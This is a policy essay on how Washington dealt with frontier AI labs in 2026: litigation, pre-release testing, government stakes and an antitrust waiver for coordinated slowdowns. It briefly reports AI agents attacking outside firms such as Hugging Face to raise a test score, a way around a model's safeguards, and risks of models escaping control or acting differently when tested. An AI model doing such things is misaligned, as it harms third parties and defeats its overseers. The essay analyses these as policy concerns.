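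On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

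### Thirty days before release

While this litigation continued, Washington was also gaining influence over which models the public could use. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a broader voluntary scheme, in which participating labs give the government access to new models up to 30 days before launch. Officials run classified tests on the models and must keep the companies' information confidential. The order expressly rejected any licensing requirement.

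On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Export controls let officials restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. They can be powerful against an online service, because a company that cannot reliably tell foreign users from American ones may have to shut out everyone.

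The Cairo Review reports that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though officials published no evidence. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, so it had reasons both to want Fable 5 available and to want it withdrawn. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. The government let both models return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

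*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, called the result a licensing system in practice. The description fits the choices a lab faces. No licensing law stops a lab from declining to give early access or launching over officials' objections, but it has seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best products off the market for 19 days. It would be reckless to treat the 30 days as optional. Some executives had already concluded that the government expected early access and regular consultation before major launches.

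An ordinary licence would in some ways be less burdensome than informal review. When the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft, the manufacturer can read the standards beforehand and challenge a written decision if the agency refuses. A lab facing an informal objection may not know which test its model failed or whether officials held a competitor to the same standard. It must also decide whether suing is worth angering the people who will judge its next model. However, formal rules take years to write, and a model that helps criminals break into computers could do its damage in weeks. That risk is a good reason for emergency powers, but it doesn't justify leaving the rules for ordinary launches unwritten.

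The public cannot judge how well the scheme works, because the benchmarks are classified and the evidence behind the June withdrawal remains undisclosed. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials were withholding details of the scheme itself. The Commerce Department even published a routine page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing programme, then removed the page shortly afterwards. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since details of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the government could publish its criteria for delaying a model, the number of models it had delayed and the length of each delay without revealing those details.

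The Cairo Review also warns that customers who fear Washington may suddenly withdraw an American model have more reason to use open models they can run themselves, and that many of the best of these are Chinese.

### Shares in the labs

By summer 2026 the US government had become a frequent investor. It held 10 percent of the chip maker Intel, a stake it had bought in 2025 partly with money Congress had set aside for grants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion.

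In the first week of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 June Trump confirmed that his officials were considering stakes too, as Deutscher reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026). He described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Asked about Sanders's idea, he said the two of them "aren't that far apart" on economics.

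For more than a year, OpenAI had been talking to the White House about donating between 1 and 5 percent of its shares, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, which might pay dividends to households. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 percent as well (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

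The payments would be small at first. If a lab worth $1 trillion gave the fund a 5 percent stake, the fund would hold $50 billion. Paying out 4 percent of that each year would divide $2 billion among roughly 130 million households, or about $15 each. A 50 percent stake would pay each household about $154. A lab that makes losses pays no dividends, so in the early years the fund would have to sell shares to pay households anything. The gift would also dilute the other shareholders, so someone who owned 10 percent of the lab before the new shares were issued would own 9.5 percent afterwards.

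Altman says the purpose of giving $50 billion in stock is to let Americans share in AI's gains. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of a Council on Foreign Relations programme, mentioned other possible motives, such as winning government contracts or making friends with Trump. These motives can coexist, and the gift could become one side of a tacit bargain.

A share of profits and a say in decisions are separate rights, and a government can take either without the other.

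| Holding or proposal | Claim on profits | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel, 2025 | None | One special share, with a veto over decisions such as closing plants |
| Intel, 2025 | 10 percent | No board seat, and the government normally votes with the board |
| OpenAI's offer, 2026 | Up to 5 percent | Not settled in public reports |
| Sanders's proposal, 2026 | 50 percent | Enough to block most shareholder votes, if the shares carry votes |

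Trump's remark about Sanders concerned only the first of these rights. The government does not need to choose directors to pay households a dividend, or to own a tenth of the company to stop a dangerous release. Votes may not help much, since British ministers seldom used their veto at Anglo-Persian. A 5 percent holding would rarely decide a vote, although a president has ways to influence a company that other small shareholders lack.

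The larger problem is that the government also regulates the labs, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi raised in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). If officials found a serious flaw in the trillion-dollar lab's new model, and withdrawing it cut the company's value by a tenth, a fund with 5 percent would lose $5 billion. The officials who test models might never think about the fund, but the politicians above them would have to explain smaller cheques to voters.

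A reasonable reply is that a small government shareholding should not corrupt regulators if tax revenue has not. The Treasury already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so it benefits when labs prosper whether or not it owns shares. On $10 billion of taxable profit, it would collect $2.1 billion in tax, while a 5 percent share of the remaining profit would be worth about $0.4 billion.

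But tax applies to every lab alike, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals. In February the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day. If the government had owned part of OpenAI then, Anthropic's lawyers could have cited that stake in court as another motive for the decision. Equal stakes in every leading lab would reduce that favouritism, but they would also give the government a financial reason to welcome higher prices across the industry and to discourage newcomers in which it held no shares.

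The talks with OpenAI were still at an early stage in July, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). No signed agreement on a stake in any frontier lab appears to have become public by early December.

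## The labs' request for antitrust and liability protection, September to December 2026

While OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares, Anthropic asked Washington for the antitrust waiver that Dario Amodei proposed in September. The waiver would cost the Treasury nothing, and of all the labs' requests it is the closest to the older bargains. The companies would be protected from antitrust suits, and in return they would take more care over their most profitable products.

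### What Amodei asked for

Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside firms, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet.

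Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Labs would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let the evaluators confirm it. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

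Only the agreement between labs raised an antitrust problem. Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the waiver for certain safety conversations and thought government mediation would help. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* instead describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Even a waiver that covers few topics can have a broad effect, because release dates for new models are one of the main things labs compete on.

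### Why a lab might not slow down alone

The best argument for an exemption is that caution is expensive for a lab whose rivals do not share it. To use invented numbers, suppose two labs each earn $10 billion a year, and a lab that slows down alone loses $6 billion of that to the other. Each also expects to lose money from AI accidents, whichever lab causes them: $8 billion if neither slows down, $6 billion if one does and $2 billion if both do. The first lab's expected result is then:

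| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | $8 billion | −$2 billion |
| Lab keeps its pace | $10 billion | $2 billion |

The lab does better by keeping its pace, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with $2 billion when they could have had $8 billion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a prisoner's dilemma in July, when OpenAI researchers were among the signers of a petition for a slower pace. Anthropic had already said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every lab to pause for six months, but no lab did.

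However, labs can sometimes pause without their rivals. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company did not wait for its rivals to join it. The argument that labs can't pause alone is stronger for a slowdown lasting months or years, when customers would have time to leave.

The example also leaves out the public, which would suffer most of the harm from a serious accident. Two labs might agree on the pace that suits them best and still go too fast for everyone else. So the argument supports a common limit, but it doesn't establish that the labs should set it.

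### Sharing a warning and delaying a product

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause looks very much like one, as Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

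Sharing safety findings is much less risky. If one lab tells its rivals about a trick that defeats its model's safeguards, each can repair its own model and still release it whenever it likes. The conversation becomes dangerous if the lab adds that its next model has failed a test and will be three months late, because its rivals then know that they can release their own models later too.

Felstead, an AI policy fellow, applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs stop work on similar models until the developer has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit to the scheme.

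| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because the labs have agreed on nothing |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Higher, because one lab's failed test can hold back another's product |
| The labs formally promise one another to pause | Highest, because a court may find the agreement illegal per se |

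A pause is more likely to hold if the labs notify one another, check compliance and punish any lab that cheats. The same steps would help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement. Price-fixing cartels need them too, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others.

A safety motive may not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards AI because an accident could harm so many people outside the industry. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and a company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage. Felstead had argued in Lawfare in March that fear of such cases was already discouraging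 labs from cooperating on safety.

He prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability levels. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, so they would need no waiver.

### An offer, an answer and a lawsuit

The labs had disagreed about regulation before September. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. Under Amodei's proposal, the agency could order every lab to wait, and the labs would not need an antitrust waiver to comply.

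Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman welcomed the September essay and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Constantin added that the labs had nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver, so an American one might still leave them exposed there.

But Altman disagreed with Amodei about the order of events. Two days after the essay appeared, he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman may have believed the work was already lawful or judged it worth the legal risk.

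On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuses them of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the arrangement. Stan points out that they rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and cite no leaked emails or minutes.

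The plaintiffs also don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, and after the engineers' case they have little need to. Their case is weaker on whether there was an agreement. A company that announces it will slow down if others do has stated a condition, and a rival that praises the idea has not necessarily promised anything. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, although several weeks of joint work on security would be different from a deal to delay models.

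The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that reasoning, a cautious company will consult its lawyers privately and keep its plans from the public, which would make safety cooperation harder to supervise.

### Who gains from a slower race

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded on 15 September that companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption set off all his "alarm bells" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they were asking for barriers that would protect established firms from newcomers. He was giving a personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set the policy. Law360 reported that the administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals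 out.

Ferguson's point about the combination is important because if the leading labs merely slowed down, a newcomer could use the time to catch up. If following a new rule also cost every developer $50 million a year (another invented figure), a lab with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $200 million in the bank would spend a quarter of its money in the first year. The newcomer could no longer exploit the pause, and the leaders could stop racing without losing their places. George Stigler expected any powerful industry to seek the state's help in controlling the entry of rivals.

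Amodei's own essay partly supports his critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", probably meaning that careful firms should not lose business to careless ones. But the firm with the largest advantage gains most from an arrangement that preserves it, and Anthropic was then ahead, according to Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch.

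Some senators had been more receptive, and earlier in 2026 had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The idea had reached Congress before Amodei's essay made it famous. Congress had not enacted any exemption when the consumers sued in September, as they noted in their complaint. The defence bill is a convenient place for such a clause because Congress passes one every year, but members voting on a huge military bill may pay little attention to a provision about AI companies.

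### Liability for accidents

An antitrust exemption would protect the labs from suits like *Buist*, but it would not limit what they owe to people their systems harm. That would take a separate protection, like the nuclear industry's liability cap for reactor owners. A lab could receive either without the other.

The labs still face claims over accidents. OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on internet policy, told NPR that AI's harms could not be reduced without strong legal liability. Shielding the labs from accident claims as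 well as antitrust suits would remove one of their main reasons to use a slowdown well.

Some labs have asked for federal preemption, in which a federal statute overrides state rules on the same subject, so that companies have one set of duties instead of many. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework of June 2026 set out preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would replace state rules. If Congress enacted preemption first, the companies would be protected from state law before anyone had defined their obligations.

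### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September the White House announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the *Buist* plaintiffs call SpaceXAI). Nvidia mainly supplies chips, while the other five companies develop AI models.

The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, a direct response to the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the announcement, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. Such controls work only if managers let employees who raise such concerns delay a launch.

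Outside auditors would also assess the companies, but the commitment describes their work only in broad terms. An auditor with an employee's access might discover that a lab had skipped a test, while one who saw only the finished model might not. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on the controls. Unlike auditors, directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they may learn of a safety problem late if they rely only on managers' reports.

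The White House announced no way to enforce any of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with misuse of AI, but he did not mention the FTC, which can sue companies that deceive the public about their products.

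Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the commitment as "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked anyway.

The commitment did not give the labs the waiver they wanted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, nevertheless told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one". The phrase was awkward because four consumers had sued several of the developers eleven days earlier for acting together.

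### Supervised talks without a waiver

Many antitrust specialists think the labs can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several existing legal routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight, allow more joint work than the public debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) is much more hostile to the companies and calls their request a ruse, but it too proposes a structure for safety talks between the labs, to serve until Washington provides better leadership.

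In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published answers from a panel of competition experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. Several recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a proposed plan. One suggested that a standards organisation could handle the safety concerns. Another warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel, so the answers may not represent the profession's views, but it had no obvious reason to choose people who opposed an exemption.

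A letter from the Justice Department would suit a plan to share incident reports. The labs could say what they would exchange and promise to leave out release dates, and officials could sit in on the meetings. A letter would be much less useful for an agreed slowdown, because the department can promise not to sue but cannot stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing. The navy encouraged RCA's founders, but another part of the government still sued them.

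One of the Chamber's experts saw a further difficulty if officials approve a slowdown because the gain in safety outweighs the loss of competition. That judgment is outside their expertise, since competition lawyers can tell whether two labs have agreed to delay a model but are poorly placed to decide whether it is dangerous enough to delay. The engineers' case may also forbid officials from weighing safety against competition in this way.

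### Anthropic turns to legislation

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

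Because of the word "imminent", officials might have to let a company release a model even if evaluators thought it had a one-in-ten chance of helping someone build a biological weapon within two years. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft could make a dangerous model even harder to stop legally. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. Anthropic had a legitimate grievance, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June without publishing any evidence. A clear threshold would protect a lab from arbitrary orders, but setting it this high would also prevent many reasonable orders.

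Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious and that by 20 October Anthropic had said it would revise the draft.

The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined what he thought a law should contain. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wanted speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and rules to slow the most advanced development more generally. He also restated the second step of his September plan, in which companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another. Now democratic governments and industry would "work together to govern the pace of AI". If Congress set the pace, the labs would not have to agree on one, and most of their antitrust problem would disappear.

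On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the leaked draft and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He acknowledged mistakes in the process. Some congressional offices had asked for the text, he explained, which meant they had invited the company to help write the rules for its own products.

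## Which terms of the old bargains would work for AI labs

A term that restrained a telephone monopoly may do little to restrain an AI lab. The Bell System avoided a break-up in 1956 partly because the Pentagon did not want to do without it. The US government buys AI from several close rivals, so in February 2026 it could drop Anthropic and announce a deal with OpenAI within hours. This competition makes the government's threats more believable, but it also means that a lab risks more by being cautious than AT&T did.

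The labs' products also change within months. Parliament reviewed the East India Company's charter every twenty years from 1793, which was often enough for a trade in tea and cotton. Amodei (2026) complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act.

Most of the labs' income comes from private customers. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's two-year agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025 alone. A threat to stop buying therefore gives officials much less leverage over a lab than over a missile maker. They have more when they can restrict a lab's sales to other customers, as they did with export controls in June 2026.

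Finally, a trained model is harder to keep in place than a reactor, because a thief can copy its files and the people who made it can join a competitor. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, though not a foreign intelligence service. Data centres are much harder to move or hide than models, so it is better to attach legal duties to them.

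### What outsiders can check

In 1981 the Pentagon relied on AT&T's own engineers to explain how much it needed AT&T. Officials depend on AI labs in a similar way, and an outside assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 suggests this will be hard to change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and documents to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

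The public has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

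A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because a rival that learned how the company had accelerated its research could do the same, which would speed up the race. But the same reason would justify withholding nearly everything a regulator needs to know, and a legislature is not a competitor. Legislators already read military secrets in private and could read Anthropic's on the same terms.

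An official who could read every document would still need colleagues who could argue with the company about what the documents meant. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, it judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026). But this kind of review depends on the company's consent. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.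 A less confident company might have blocked publication, and the public might never have known about the review.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two, as once seemed true of telephones. Economists write this as C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q. If AI has costs like these, competition between labs will eventually leave only one, and a regulated monopoly may be the best outcome available.

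Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that much of the AI industry is already a monopoly or close to one. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate important parts of chip production, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud. Training a model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs very little, so firms with the most customers have an advantage. Those customers may also supply data that helps improve the next model. The supply chain has stayed fairly stable while the products have changed, so they reject the claim that AI changes too fast to regulate. They warn that waiting gives the companies time to entrench themselves.

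Goldstein and Salib argue that the market for AI models is large enough to support several labs. They cite rough figures of $1 billion to train OpenAI's GPT-5 and $5 billion to answer users' questions, against revenue of more than $13 billion. Several labs can each recover $1 billion in training costs from a market that large, whereas two railways between the same small towns may both go bankrupt.

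Latecomers can also catch up cheaply. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. DeepSeek trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research, and V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. User data also matters less than it once did, because labs now improve their models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the reasoning that succeeded. Engineers have to build good problems for this, and a large customer base helps them little.

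So far, the evidence on AI models favors Goldstein and Salib over Narechania and Sitaraman. Google looked like the natural monopolist in 2017, and two start-ups overtook it. But Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where Narechania and Sitaraman's evidence is strongest.

METR's finding also raises the possibility that a lab could widen its lead without user data, by using its own AI to speed up its research. If the AI doubles the pace of research, the lab makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. A follower that stays six months behind is then twice as far behind in ability, and it may not have AI good enough to close the gap. A government has no economic reason to grant a lab a monopoly now, but it should keep checking whether the followers are still catching up.

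### The old terms applied to AI

| Term, with a precedent | What it needs in order to work | Does AI meet the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date (East India Company, opened to rivals in 1813) | Legislators willing to let protection lapse, and outsiders who want it to | Yes, if the term is a year or two |
| Written limits on a veto (Anglo-Persian, 1914, veto little used) | Agreement on which decisions affect security | Partly, since officials can list dangers but the list will date quickly |
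| Open licensing (Bell patents, 1956, more inventions by others) | Knowledge that outsiders can use safely, and a market for their products | Yes for safety methods, no for the most dangerous models |
| Separate promoter and regulator (US nuclear power, 1975, partial success) | A regulator with its own experts and access | Not yet, because the Commerce Department both tests models and promotes exports |
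| Pooled liability (US reactors, 1975, never called on for a large accident) | Many members, and losses that they can survive | No for catastrophes, because there are too few labs |
| Performance conditions (South Korean exports, 1970s, rapid growth) | A measure that the firm cannot easily manipulate | Partly, because outsiders can run tests but models may behave differently in use |
| A surviving rival (lost in US military launches in 2006) | A second supplier that can take over | Yes, for now |
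| A planned exit (Bell System, 1984, service continued) | Time to prepare, and a court or agency that can enforce the plan | Partly, because customers can switch but nobody has planned for the model files |

Having a surviving rival is the most valuable of these terms because it makes other penalties usable. Most governments had to pay for a rival, but Washington currently gets one free. A state could easily lose this advantage by accident, such as by lending to one lab, approving a merger between two, or letting one supplier handle so much secret work that no other firm has the clearances to replace that supplier.

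Legal protection with an expiry date suits AI labs better than it suited the East India Company, which had forts to maintain. A lab recovers the cost of a model within a year or two, because by then it has replaced the model. Data centres last longer, but a lab can rent them to someone else if its protection lapses. The danger is that a president could use renewals to ask for shares or political favours, much as eighteenth-century ministers used them to raise money. The law should therefore specify in advance what a lab has to prove to get another term.

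A good performance condition needs a judge with no stake in the result. Foreign shipowners filled that role for South Korea's shipyards. For AI labs, officials could measure how quickly a lab repairs a flaw that outsiders report, or how often its models break into systems they were told to leave alone. They should avoid rewarding a lab for the share of its computing power it devotes to safety, because that would repeat the mistake of ICL's 1968 research-spending target.

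Open licensing would suit safety methods better than dangerous models. A lab that discovers how to detect a model hiding its intentions could license the method to everyone, and the public would gain each time a competitor used it. But if a lab released a model that could design a biological weapon, nobody could recall the copies. This problem did not arise under the 1956 decree, because a transistor patent in the wrong hands did little damage.

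The files also make a planned exit more complicated. A bankrupt railway's creditors take over its tracks, but a bankrupt lab's creditors would take over a model that foreign governments and criminals want, while the lab's security staff were looking for other jobs. A sensible agreement would name the organisation that guards or deletes the files and set aside money for this while the lab could still afford it.

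### Four competing designs

Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, proposed a "grand bargain" in Foreign Affairs in 2025. The government would help the labs obtain electricity, recruit foreign researchers and keep out spies. In return, the labs would help defence and intelligence agencies use AI and work with the government on its risks. The plan doesn't require giving any lab a monopoly, because officials can offer these favours to every lab. It is weaker on enforcement, since a government cannot easily take back a power station or a researcher's visa. The two sides may also understand the bargain differently. Anthropic was helping the Pentagon willingly in 2025, and within months the two were in court over what that help had to include.

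Belfield goes much further, proposing that the United States and its allies form a public-private partnership to carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot project, grow gradually, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one controlled by a technology giant or a single country. Companies would join to get advanced chips. He notes that governments can control these chips more easily than nuclear equipment because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

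The partnership would end the race between its members and give officials direct knowledge of the technology. But absorbing the other projects would leave governments no rival to turn to if the partnership's project became careless or backed the wrong method. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on huge amounts of computing power, and accepts that large improvements in algorithms would make his proposals much less compelling. If costs halve every eight months, a training run that requires $10 billion and a guarded site today will cost $1.25 billion in two years. The partnership would have to monitor a growing number of companies able to repeat its work.

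Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to regulate the private companies and build public alternatives. They would borrow rules from railway and telephone law that separate a company's lines of business, require it to serve customers on equal terms, make its products work with those of other companies and, in some cases, control its prices. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal have also argued that a government with its own AI would depend less on a few contractors.

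Price control is the least suitable of these tools. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million units of input text for its best model in early 2025 and $1.25 for a better one that August. A commission that reviewed prices once a year would have kept the old price in place for most of that time. Equal treatment is more promising, because a business that builds its product on a lab's model needs some protection if the lab starts competing with it.

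Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run lab would succeed, because private companies already have enormous sums to invest and compete fiercely for the same scarce engineers. That is a strong objection if the public lab has to win customers. It is much weaker if the lab's purpose is to train officials to notice what is missing from a document like METR's, because a lab a year behind the leaders could still do that.

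They advise doing "nothing, at least for now" about the labs' market power. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they cannot profit from them. Nobody can predict which approach to AI will succeed, so it is better for several companies to make expensive bets than for a regulator to choose. China's experience supports this view, since officials could not have picked DeepSeek in 2017.

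The arm's-length position doesn't have to be an argument against safety law, though it is often used as one. Goldstein and Salib both work with the Center for AI Safety, and their essay is about prices and innovation. A government could leave the market alone and still punish a lab for releasing a dangerous model. But it could not stay at arm's length from companies whose products its armed forces use, and Washington had already given up some of its distance by withdrawing two models in June.

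### A one-year permission to pause

Antitrust law makes it risky for the labs to promise one another a pause. Suppose Congress passed the following law to allow it:

1. For twelve months, AI labs may agree to stop training their most capable models. They may not discuss prices, customers, wages or models that have already passed their tests.
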